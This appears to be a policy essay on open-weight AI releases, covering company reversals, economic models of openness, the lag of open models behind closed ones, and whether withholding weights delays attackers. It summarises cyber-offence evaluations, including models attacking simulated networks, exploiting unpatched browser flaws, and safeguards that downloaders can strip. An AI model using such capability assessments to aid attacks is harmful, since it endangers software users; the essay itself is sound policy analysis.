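When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to generate misleading news and spam. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it released the full model.

OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights. When it announced its API in June 2020, it gave three reasons for selling access instead. The income would help pay for research, few organisations could run such a large model anyway, and OpenAI could respond more easily to misuse. The first and third reasons still apply, but the second is now much weaker because hosting companies rent out even the largest open models.

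OpenAI's closed policy never covered everything. The company published Whisper, a speech-recognition model, and some government-backed AI projects have built on it, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a Consensus Drift newsletter article based on an index of such projects.

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that changing course was not its highest priority. Six months later OpenAI released GPT-OSS under the Apache 2.0 licence. The timing suggests competition from DeepSeek influenced the decision, but OpenAI may already have been considering an open model.

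*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI kept its flagship models closed, so GPT-OSS added to what it sold. Users took up GPT-OSS quickly, so the long gap between OpenAI's open language models doesn't seem to have put them off.

### Meta's two reversals

Meta published the weights of its Llama models until 2025. It then changed direction twice in 2026.

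| Date | Model | How Meta released it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Open weights |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Meta's app and website, with a private API preview |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion weights | Open weights, Apache 2.0 licence |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Closed |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion weights | Open weights, Meta's own licence |

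Muse Spark was at first harder to get than rival closed models. Other companies sold API access to theirs, while Meta offered only a preview to selected partners (Fortune, 2026). But Meta never presented its switch to closed release as permanent. On launch day its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the Muse family would include new open source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

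Meta said it withheld Muse Spark's weights for safety reasons. Consensus Drift quotes its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, as saying the model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". Before Meta added safeguards, Muse Spark had crossed the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological capabilities. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) said the finished product was within safe margins "given its deployment context". Some of its protection came from guardrails in the surrounding system, which people who download weights can leave out.

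Meta's next steps fit this explanation. It gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before publishing it. The purpose, according to the model card quoted in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026), was to make the model more robust when it runs without system guardrails. Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is probably a version of Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta had already replaced with 1.3.

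Performance may also have played a part. In the Korean news report *저커버그, '폐쇄형' 오픈AI·앤트로픽 정조준⋯"소수 기업이 독점해선 안 돼"*, 설 (2026) writes that Meta turned to closed models after Llama fell short of expectations. It is not obvious why a disappointing open model would make a company close the next one. Perhaps Meta had more to protect, since it said its new training methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power.

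When Zuckerberg returned to open weights in August, he gave a political reason. He warned in an essay against letting a few companies, institutions or governments control advanced AI, and argued for distributing it widely (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). He also wanted American open models to compete with Chinese ones. He complained that American developers faced more restrictions on training data (Geo News, 2026, *Meta launches new AI model Muse Glimmer as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*).

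Meta's releases fit these principles only partly. If wide distribution were Meta's overriding aim, it would presumably have published Muse Wonder as well as Muse Spark Open. According to Lambert, Muse Spark Open was behind the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, while Muse Wonder was about as good as OpenAI's and Google's leading models at the time, so Meta could sell it in competition with them. Safety could also explain why Muse Wonder stayed closed, since a stronger model may be more dangerous.

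The licence also points to a commercial motive. Companies that use Muse Spark Open in their products and take in more than $20 million a month across their whole business need a separate agreement with Meta. This requirement could let Meta collect some of the money that others earn from the model, but it doesn't make the model safer. Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run on a PC with one graphics card, came with no such condition. Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*, gives its licence as plain Apache 2.0.

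### Why Llama's popularity didn't hold Meta back

If publishing weights locked in the publisher, Meta should have found it hard to stop releasing Llama's weights, because the models had hundreds of millions of downloads and governments had built on them. Consensus Drift describes an index of 50 government-backed projects to build large language models outside the United States and China. As of January 2026, 23 had disclosed using existing open models. Llama accounted for 14 of the 36 models they named, including those behind national projects in Saudi Arabia, Indonesia, Taiwan, Greece and Chile.

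When Muse Spark came out without weights, these projects had reason to worry that they might need another base for their next version. But most of the burden of switching would have fallen on them, not Meta. They could keep using the Llama weights they already had, and Meta earned nothing directly when they did. A large group of users can therefore depend on a company's open models without giving the company much reason to publish another.

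The open ecosystem made it easy for Meta to return to open release, because volunteers and other companies had kept improving the software for running open models while Meta was releasing closed ones. On the day Meta released Muse Spark Open, seven hosting services offered it, and it ran on vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and several other programs, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

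Companies that switch attract more attention than those that don't. Anthropic has kept its Claude models closed throughout, and many small developers publish everything they make. Staying with one method doesn't show that a company is locked in, since its original reasons may still apply. Of the 50 government-backed projects, 43 have published weights or plan to. Those that trained a model from scratch generally publish too, so the licence of an existing open model can't explain their choice.

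Meta may find it harder to switch again. Zuckerberg said in August that he would give Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models. If they use that power, a future decision to publish a model could depend on more than his own view.

### Chinese developers that hold models back

Chinese companies publish most of the best open models, but they keep some models closed. In September 2025 Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max, which has more than a trillion weights, and offered it only through its own services. Alderson wrote in *Open weights are quietly closing up* (2026) that Alibaba was increasingly releasing models first, or only, through its API. Consensus Drift also saw signs that the company was becoming more closed. Neither source gives Alibaba's own reasons.

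Alibaba has a commercial reason to hold back its largest models. It sells access to Qwen through its cloud business, and publishing the weights would let other hosts compete for those customers. Its smaller models bring in less hosting income because people can run them on their own machines, but they encourage developers to learn Qwen. By August 2026, however, a Reuters story carried by Geo News had listed Qwen3.8-Max among the leading open-weight models. If that is right, Alibaba has begun publishing its top-range models too.

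Moonshot found ways to earn more without keeping its weights private. It published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model, and until then customers could get K3 only from Moonshot. The K3 licence then required larger hosting businesses to sign an agreement. The earlier licence for Kimi K2.6 was less strict. According to Alderson, it required companies with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name in their products. Lambert reports that several prominent open developers now use revenue thresholds like these to get a share of what hosts earn.

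DeepSeek, by contrast, made its licences more permissive, so Chinese developers have not all followed the same commercial path. Government policy could also affect their decisions, because Beijing has drafted its own controls.

### How openness can win or lose a customer

Openness can help a developer attract customers, but it can also help a rival take them away. Xu and colleagues built a mathematical model of this trade-off, which they last revised in November 2026. It has two periods and one customer, a company that adapts an AI model to make an application. In the first period, only one developer offers an AI model. In the second, a rival offers an equally capable one, and the customer chooses between them.

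The result depends mainly on three quantities:

- The fee, w, is what the customer pays the developer for each unit of use.
- Openness, η, measures how much the developer's published information, tools and permissions reduce the cost of adapting its model. Weights are only part of it, so a closed model with good documentation can score above zero.
- Learning strength, k, measures how much each unit of use in the first period helps the customer adapt the same developer's model in the second. In the basic version, this experience is no help with the rival's model.

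In the paper's main example, the customer earns 5 for each unit of use, the fee is either 2.5 or 0.5, and openness ranges from 0 to 1.5. More adaptation improves the application, so people use it more. In the model, use equals the amount of adaptation, Q, and this adaptation costs the customer Q² ÷ (1 + η) in the first period.

One more unit earns the customer 5 − w after the fee and adds 2Q ÷ (1 + η) to its costs. The customer keeps adapting until these are equal, which gives first-period use of:

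Q₁ = (1 + η) × (5 − w) ÷ 2

A low fee and high openness both increase use. In the second period, both developers charge 0.5 and choose full openness, because there is no later period in which it could help a competitor. The customer's costs then differ in only one respect. If it stays, its experience divides the cost of adaptation by 1 + kQ₁. If it leaves, what the first developer published divides the cost by 1 + η, because some of that material also works with the rival's model. The customer therefore stays if:

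kQ₁ ≥ η

In other words, what the customer has learned about the first model must be worth at least as much as the help that openness gives the rival. Substituting the formula for Q₁ gives the highest openness at which the developer can still keep its customer:

η = k(5 − w) ÷ [2 − k(5 − w)]

If k is 0.2 and the fee is 2.5, this limit is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 0.33. With a fee of 0.5, it rises to 0.9 ÷ 1.1, or 0.82. The customer uses the model more and learns more about it when the fee is lower, so the developer can publish more without losing the customer.

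The developer has three strategies worth considering. Under Harvest, it charges the high fee and chooses full openness, which earns as much as possible in the first period but loses the customer. Under Defend, it charges the high fee but limits openness to keep the customer. Under Dominate, it keeps the customer by charging the low fee and allowing more openness than under Defend.

| Learning strength, k | Profit from Harvest | Profit from Defend | Profit from Dominate | Openness the developer chooses |
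|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.81 | 6.79 | 5.08 | 1.5 (Harvest) |
| 0.2 | 7.81 | 7.92 | 7.16 | 0.33 (Defend) |
| 0.25 | 7.81 | 8.64 | 9.00 | 1.29 (Dominate) |

When k is 0.2, a developer using Harvest sells 3.125 units at 2.5 each in the first period, for a profit of 7.81, and earns nothing in the second. A developer using Defend earns only 4.17 in the first period, from 1.67 units, but earns another 3.75 in the second by selling 7.5 units at 0.5 each. Its total is 7.92, so it gives up almost half of its early income to keep the customer and comes out slightly ahead.

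The developer switches from Harvest to Defend when k reaches 0.192, and from Defend to Dominate at 0.237. At the first switch, openness drops from 1.5 to about 0.32. It then rises slowly to 0.42 as learning gets stronger, and jumps to 1.14 at the second switch. So a developer may restrict openness when its hold on customers is moderate, but be fairly open when that hold is weak or strong.

### The openness trap

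A government might try to stop developers from restricting openness by requiring them all to choose maximum openness. In this model, the customer would then always leave in the second period, so the developer would have no reason to charge a low fee at first and would choose Harvest.

Xu and colleagues judge the effect by adding the three companies' profits to the benefit people get from the application. When k is 0.1, the requirement changes nothing, because the developer would have chosen Harvest anyway. When k is 0.2, it replaces Defend and the total rises from 56 to 154. The fee stays at 2.5, but both models become much cheaper to adapt.

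The requirement can do harm when it replaces Dominate. If k is 0.26, the developer would choose openness of 1.41 and a fee of 0.5 without the requirement. With it, openness rises only to 1.5, but the fee rises to 2.5, and use in the first period falls from 5.4 to 3.1 units. Total benefit falls by 13.0 in that period. It rises by 8.4 in the second period because the rival's model is cheaper to adapt, which leaves a net loss of 4.6, or about 3%. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

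In the main example, the trap is small. It exists only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, and the loss is always below 9%. When k is 0.25, the developer would still choose Dominate, but the requirement raises the total from 145 to 154. Above 0.267, the customer would stay even with full openness, so the requirement would no longer force the developer to give up on keeping the customer. Different fees or costs could widen the trap, and nobody has measured these quantities for a real company. The example is a reason to check how developers would change their prices, but a weak argument against openness rules in general.

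The trap can also disappear when some of the customer's experience is useful with the rival's model. In an extension, Xu and colleagues add a parameter for the strength of this transferable learning, on the same scale as k. In their main example, where k is about 0.26, the trap disappears once this parameter exceeds about 0.005. The trap therefore seems unlikely for developers who fine-tune open models, since much of their work carries over to another model family. It is more plausible for a company whose prompts suit only one closed model.

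Other changes also remove the trap. In a variant with a high fee of 2.25, the trap exists at a k of 0.26 but disappears if each unit of use costs the customer an extra 0.25 in computing or other expenses. It can also disappear if the published material helps a rival less. A rule that made developers show documents only to a regulator might not help rivals at all, though Xu and colleagues don't claim that such a rule would be better overall. And if a developer had been limiting openness to keep a rival out of the market, forcing it to publish more could let the rival in and raise the total benefit.

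A subsidy can backfire in a similar way. In another example, the low fee is 0.8 and the government pays the customer 0.5 for each unit of use. For a narrow range of k, the subsidy leads the developer to switch from Dominate to Defend and raise its fee to 2.5. The customer then pays 2.0 after the subsidy, instead of the 0.8 it would have paid without one, and the developer publishes less.

### Comparing the model with real decisions

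The model's biggest simplification is to assume that both developers' AI models are equally capable. In practice, a customer may leave a familiar model for a much better one, or stay with the best model even when switching is easy. Capability also seems important to what developers publish. Meta and OpenAI both kept a stronger model closed when they released open weights. Each developer in Xu and colleagues' analysis has only one AI model, so it can't publish a weaker model and sell a stronger one.

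Another difficulty is that the model's fee is the price of using the developer's own service. The model leaves out customers who run the weights themselves or rent them from another host. Because customers have these alternatives, a developer that publishes weights may be unable to charge the high fee that makes Harvest profitable. Licences like Moonshot's and Meta's, which require some companies to reach an agreement with the developer, may bring the market closer to the model by giving the developer a share of other hosts' income, if companies comply. Lambert expects many to ignore Meta's licence.

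In Xu and colleagues' economic model, a developer that owns its main customer always chooses full openness, because it can't lose that customer to a rival. Meta resembled this case in April 2026, when it used Muse Spark mainly in its own products, yet it kept the weights private. Meta could give its own staff everything they needed without publishing it. The economic model doesn't allow for this, because its single measure of openness doesn't distinguish between helping the customer and helping everyone.

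In the model, openness falls and then rises across markets with different values of k, but within any one market the developer is at least as open in the second period as in the first. This pattern doesn't by itself justify matching Meta's history to the strategies, with Llama as Harvest, Muse Spark as Defend and Muse Spark Open as Dominate. Explaining Meta's changes would require evidence that customers' learning, the fees or the competition had changed between April and October 2026. The model also leaves out safety, which is the reason Meta gave for withholding the weights.

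The reversals are still good evidence that one open or closed release does not commit a company to the next, but they are much weaker evidence about which commercial motive was at work. A low fee, generous openness and loyal customers would fit Dominate, but so would a better model or better marketing, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

Xu and colleagues propose an experiment to measure learning directly. Researchers would randomly assign teams to use a developer's model for different lengths of time, then give every team new tasks with that model or a rival's. For example, teams without experience might need 120 hours to reach a set quality with the first model, while experienced teams need 100. The benefit of learning is then 120 ÷ 100 − 1, or 0.2. If the same experience cuts the time needed with the rival's model from 120 hours to 115, the transferable part is only about 0.04, so teams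 would lose most of the benefit by switching. They haven't run the experiment, but a large company that already uses several models could try it with its own staff.

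## What can no longer be undone once weights are public?

Meta could stop publishing its leading model's weights in April 2026, but it could not take back the Llama weights people had already downloaded. The same is true for any developer that publishes weights. This irreversibility applies to a single release, so it differs from path dependence, which is about how one choice influences the next.

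Irreversibility and path dependence can each occur without the other. If a company publishes a model that hardly anyone uses and keeps all its later models closed, the release is irreversible but has not shaped what came after it. The QWERTY keyboard is path dependent but reversible, since anyone willing to retrain can switch to another layout.

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it can't recall them afterward. If OpenAI had published the full GPT-2 at once in 2019 and then found serious misuse, it could not have withdrawn the model.

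The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publishing a model's weights permanently ends the control a developer would have over a closed model, and that users can remove the safeguards built into the weights. But this permanence also benefits honest users. A hospital that builds a service on downloaded weights knows that the developer can't alter or discontinue them.

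A model can become less dangerous even while it remains available. One that finds flaws in today's software becomes less useful to attackers as people repair those flaws, though other dangerous knowledge may not go out of date. The harm from a release also depends on how soon someone else would have published an equally capable model.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The frontier lag is the time between the best closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. In July 2026, AISI put the lag at four to seven months for cyber capability (skill at finding and exploiting security flaws). It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

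AISI used two kinds of test. In one, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from problems for a technically minded beginner to ones for experts. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

In the other test, models had to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network by themselves. One network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which came out a little under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models for cyber. AISI gives these results less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks. A model may also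 stall because it can't sustain a long plan, even if it has the hacking skills. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show how the models would do against a well-protected company.

The open models were cheaper. A full run on a network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, although this wouldn't help if the model always got stuck at the same step.

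CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested GLM-5.2 and judged that it was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Other estimates cover a wider range of abilities. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single index. It also has an index for cyber skills alone, which Barry used for the October 2026 estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a more recent figure, based on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

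| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| The same analysis | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
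| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General index, best open model | 93 days |
| The same index | Best American open model | 177 days |

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend heavily on the type of benchmark. Developers can see the questions in a public benchmark and may train their models to do well on them. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open models do this more aggressively, which would explain why their models tend to do worse on private tests. If so, estimates from public benchmarks understate the lag.

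The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's research list, *Open-weight models*, gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. An open model can therefore be close to the best closed models overall but further behind on a skill that matters for a particular risk.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of these samples. This is a lenient test. Requiring the open model to have the higher estimated score would have lengthened the average lag from four months to six.

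The lag of open models behind closed ones also depends on the day it is measured. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, although neither model had changed. The lag grows by one day every day until someone publishes a better open model. If a new open model came out every 90 days and was always 64 days behind at release, the lag would rise from 64 to 154 days between releases and average about 109 days.

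It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI found that it had narrowed for cyber, but Epoch AI's overall average rose from three months for 2023 to October 2025 to four months in early 2026. Raschka's release-day figures show no steady trend:

- Llama 3.1 405B: 71 days
- DeepSeek R1: 130 days
- Kimi K3: 95 days
- Kimi K3.1 Pro: 64 days
- Amazon Ergo: 175 days

All these estimates measure the lag from a closed model's public release. Companies may have stronger unreleased models, so the lag behind what their own researchers can use may be longer. AISI also warned against assuming that open models would soon repeat the unusually large jumps in cyber capability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

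An open model can be dangerous even if it lags behind closed ones. GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, was months behind the best closed models on cyber. Yet Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that it could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser for which Mozilla had written fixes that had not yet reached users. It did this for six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

### What a few months are worth

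A lag of several months matters more when models are improving quickly. Researchers at the evaluation organisation METR measure progress with a "time horizon", which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. They express this length as the time a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a lag corresponds to this ratio between the closed and open models' time horizons:

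ratio = 2^(lag in months ÷ 3.6)

At AISI's four-month lag, the best closed model would handle tasks about 2.2 times as long as an open model could, and at a seven-month lag, the ratio would be about 3.8. If the best closed model could complete tasks that take a person 24 hours, an open model four months behind would manage tasks of about 11 hours, and one seven months behind would manage tasks of about six.

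This calculation is only an illustration, because it combines a lag in cyber capability with a growth rate from mostly software tasks. It also assumes that open models follow the same path as closed ones a few months later. The ratios don't come from measurements of the time horizons of GLM-5.2 and its closed rivals.

Equal proportional increases in task length don't represent equal gains in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Difficulty rose more regularly with task length outside the 2-to-30-minute range, so the problem may be smaller for today's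 leading models.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A 10% error either way would widen the range of ratios to about 2.0–4.5. The time horizons were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

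### Whom does withholding delay?

AISI regards the lag as preparation time for defenders, who may be able to use the best closed models to fix software before attackers get similar models without safeguards. But keeping a model closed delays only people who can't get a substitute. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare how long different groups have to wait.

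Restricting access to a model could delay a volunteer who maintains a widely used program more than it delays a well-funded attacker. The attacker might steal the weights, train a copy on the model's answers, buy access through a middleman, or use a comparable foreign model. The volunteer may lack the money or contacts for any of these.

In Commey's main example, well-resourced attackers obtain an adequate substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year, and defenders at 0.70. The model assumes that the chance of finding one in the next week stays the same however long someone has been looking. The average wait is 1 divided by the rate, or 1.05 years for attackers and 1.43 years for defenders. The chance of having a substitute after *t* years is:

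1 − e^(−rate × *t*)

After one year without a release, 61% of attackers and 50% of defenders would have a substitute. An immediate release would give everyone in both groups the model, which would raise the share with access by 39 percentage points for attackers and 50 for defenders. An individual defender would still find a substitute before an individual attacker 42% of the time. Commey chose the rates as illustrations and did not estimate them from data.

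A larger gain for defenders doesn't necessarily make release the better policy. Several other terms in Commey's model can reverse the ranking:

- Amateur attackers. People with little money or skill may have almost no chance of finding a substitute, so publication gives them nearly the whole capability at once.
- Usefulness. Attackers may get more from the model than defenders do. If it is five times as useful to them, release can help them more even when most of them would have found a substitute anyway.
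- Protection. Release helps only if defenders turn access into working repairs. More defenders can cover more kinds of software, but they may be slower than attackers to put a model to use.
- Safeguards. Even removable safeguards may deter amateurs, but they can also obstruct legitimate security work.
- Irreversible losses. The model includes a one-off cost for harm that arises because nobody can recall the weights.

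Commey used these terms to compare four policies for a developer. Under the main assumptions, giving selected defenders early access before publishing the model scored best at −1.07, just ahead of publishing it immediately with safeguards at −1.11. Keeping the model closed scored −1.46, and publishing it with minimal restrictions scored −1.96. The units have no everyday meaning, and only the differences between scores matter.

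These results depend heavily on the assumed cost of irreversibility. Commey set it at 0.38 for release with safeguards and at zero for a closed model. Each unit of cost lowers the score by one unit, so keeping the model closed would beat immediate release with safeguards if the cost of that release were more than about 0.73. Nobody has measured this cost, and people who worry about rare disasters will choose a much higher number than people who don't. Keeping a model closed could also cause permanent losses, for example if a thief stole the weights or everyone depended on one service that failed.

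Commey tried 2,048 combinations of the assumptions to see how much they mattered. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 44%, early access for defenders in 31%, closed access in 18% and minimally restricted release in 7%. The share for closed access fell to 8% when the assumptions varied over a narrower range and rose to 32% over a wider one. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they don't measure how likely each policy is to be right.

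Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, discussed a June 2026 warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. Uren took it to mean that governments could no longer keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious people. If attackers already have a substitute, withholding another AI model from them achieves nothing in Commey's model, and it can be justified only by preventing misuse by others or an irreversible loss. However, a substitute can be adequate for one job and not another. GLM-5.2 did well on short cyber tasks but stalled partway through a long attack, so withholding a stronger model could still delay attackers who needed it to complete a long attack.

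### A head start for defenders

Early access protects people only if the chosen defenders put repairs in place before attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. Let *d* be the rate at which defenders finish deploying their protection, *a* the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and *t* the length of the head start in years. Commey's formula for the chance of success is:

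*d* ÷ (*d* + *a*) × (1 − e^(−(*d* + *a*) × *t*))

The first part is the chance that defenders would finish before attackers find a substitute if the head start never ended. The second is the chance that either group succeeds before the public release.

Suppose defenders take six months on average, a rate of 2 a year, and get a six-month head start. With Commey's attacker rate of 0.95, the first part is 2 ÷ 2.95, or 0.68, and the second is 0.77. Multiplying them gives a chance of about 52%. Using Commey's own deployment rate of 2.5 a year would raise the chance to 60%.

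The middle of AISI's range for the cyber lag is 5.5 months. If attackers had to wait that long on average for a substitute, they would get one at a rate of about 2.18 a year, and the defenders' chance of success would fall to 42%.

| What happens first | Attackers wait 1.05 years on average | Attackers wait 5.5 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders deploy protection | 52% | 42% |
| Attackers find a substitute | 25% | 46% |
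| The developer publishes the weights | 23% | 12% |

When substitutes arrive quickly, faster repairs help much more than a longer head start. In the 5.5-month case, doubling the head start to a year would raise the chance of success from 42% to only 47%. Halving the average deployment time to three months would raise it to 62%.

The 42% figure assumes that the lag is an average and that some attackers find a substitute almost immediately. If every attacker got one exactly 5.5 months after the defenders got the model, the defenders' chance would be 60%. The real lag probably falls between these cases, since companies publish models on particular dates but attackers may steal or copy one earlier.

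Z.ai chose a much shorter delay for GLM-5.3, announcing in August 2026 that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If defenders take six months on average to repair their systems, a two-week head start would give them only about a 7% chance of finishing in time. Z.ai planned to use the delay to test the model and strengthen its safety and security controls, which could be worthwhile even if few outsiders finished their repairs.

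The formula describes a single typical deployment, but some organisations repair their systems in days and others take years. Some repairs don't work, and a chosen defender could leak the model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* presents two views of who benefits. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, which had used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself in July 2026, argued that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, called this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

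Hugging Face's experience shows that an open model can help a skilled company in an emergency. It is weaker evidence that one would help hospitals, which may not have staff who can use it. Experts can also run short of time. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described an "onslaught" of serious software flaws in October 2026 and cited a report that emergency security teams were under strain. If such teams face more flaws than they can handle, their deployment rate will fall just when a head start depends on it.

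### How much risk does each release add?

Sayash Kapoor and colleagues made an earlier argument based on substitutes in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that people should judge an open model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what people could already do with other technology, such as closed models or web searches. If a search engine would help a criminal just as much, publishing the model adds little risk, even if its answers look alarming. Commey notes that Kapoor and colleagues traced both the benefits and the harms of open models to the same two features: users can adapt them, and nobody can monitor them well.

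This is still a sensible way to assess a single release, but conclusions from 2024 may not apply to the much stronger models of 2026. The result also depends on which other models are already public. Amazon's Ergo scored 323 on the index that Raschka used. When Amazon published it on 1 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, had been public for almost four weeks. By this measure, Ergo was no more capable than what people could already download, although it could still add risk if it was better at a particular dangerous task or easier to run.

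One reply is that many small additions can add up to a large one. Epoch AI's capability scores for four open models show how this could happen.

| Model | Release | Score | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 145.8 | |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 1.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 3.4 |

The first two increases are well within the uncertainty of the scores, so someone who compared each new model only with the previous one might have found no clear difference. But the total increase over nine months was 5.8 points. For comparison, GPT-5.5 scored about 8 points higher than GPT-5. These scores measure general ability, and risk may rise more slowly or more suddenly. Assessors could notice a gradual rise by also comparing each model with what was available at a fixed earlier date.

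Each developer can also excuse releasing its model by arguing that withholding it would achieve nothing, because a rival will soon publish something similar. That may be true for each of them, but attackers might have to wait much longer for a similar model if all developers held back.

Commey's model doesn't capture this, because it covers one developer's decision and holds the attackers' rate fixed. Suppose, for illustration, that other companies' open models contribute 0.55 to the attackers' rate of 0.95 per year, and theft and other routes contribute the rest. If all those companies stopped publishing, the rate would fall to 0.40 and the average wait would rise from 1.05 to 2.5 years. Defenders would lose the same source of substitutes, so they would wait longer too.

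The benefits of many small releases, such as cheaper services, independent research and better security tools, can also add up. The reply to Kapoor and colleagues is therefore a good reason to assess releases together, but it doesn't establish that their combined effect is harmful.

Irreversibility can still affect later decisions through these comparisons. Because nobody can withdraw Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, the next developer with a similar model can always argue that publishing it adds little risk. Each release therefore makes releases of similarly capable models easier to defend, which could produce a form of path dependence even though no developer has to publish. The argument is much weaker for a model far more capable than any already public.

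## Can governments still change the rules on release?

Governments can't recall weights that are already public, but they can still decide what developers may publish next and who may use it. By December 2026, neither the United States, China nor the European Union had banned developers from publishing weights. US officials had considered at least six proposals against Chinese open models since the start of 2025 and backed away from each. Permission to publish may have become hard to withdraw, or officials may not have wanted to withdraw it badly enough.

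### How permission could defend itself

Applied to AI, Pierson's argument about politics implies that every year a government permits open models adds to the number of people who would oppose restricting them. Suppose a government lets anyone publish and download weights. A hospital group runs a free model on its own servers to summarise patient notes, a start-up sells a legal research tool built on Qwen, and a university teaches its students on Llama. None of them had a view on AI rules before. When a minister proposes a licence for powerful open models a few years later, each knows it would face a specific cost, such as retraining a model or finding a new supplier. The people the licence would protect are spread across the country and will never learn which attack it prevented, so the opponents are easier to organise than the supporters.

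Wide use of open models can also create opposition to them. Closed developers lose customers to them, and security agencies worry about what attackers can download. A cheap foreign model that is nearly as good as the best American ones alarms politicians more than an obscure one does. Wider use could therefore make governments either more or less likely to keep allowing open release.

If permission to release models is entrenching itself, we would expect people who built on free models to oppose changing the rules, officials to give way because of that opposition, and the opposition to grow as more people use the models. A rule can also last for other reasons, such as each new government happening to agree with it.

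### American policy before Kimi K3

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, advised the Biden administration to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them yet. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. Waiting kept the government's legal options open, but it also let developers continue releasing model weights that can't be recalled.

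The Biden administration issued an export rule in January 2025, during its last week in office. Companies would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The rule exempted published weights, regardless of the computing used to train them. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, so each stronger open release could have removed the licence requirement for some closed models.

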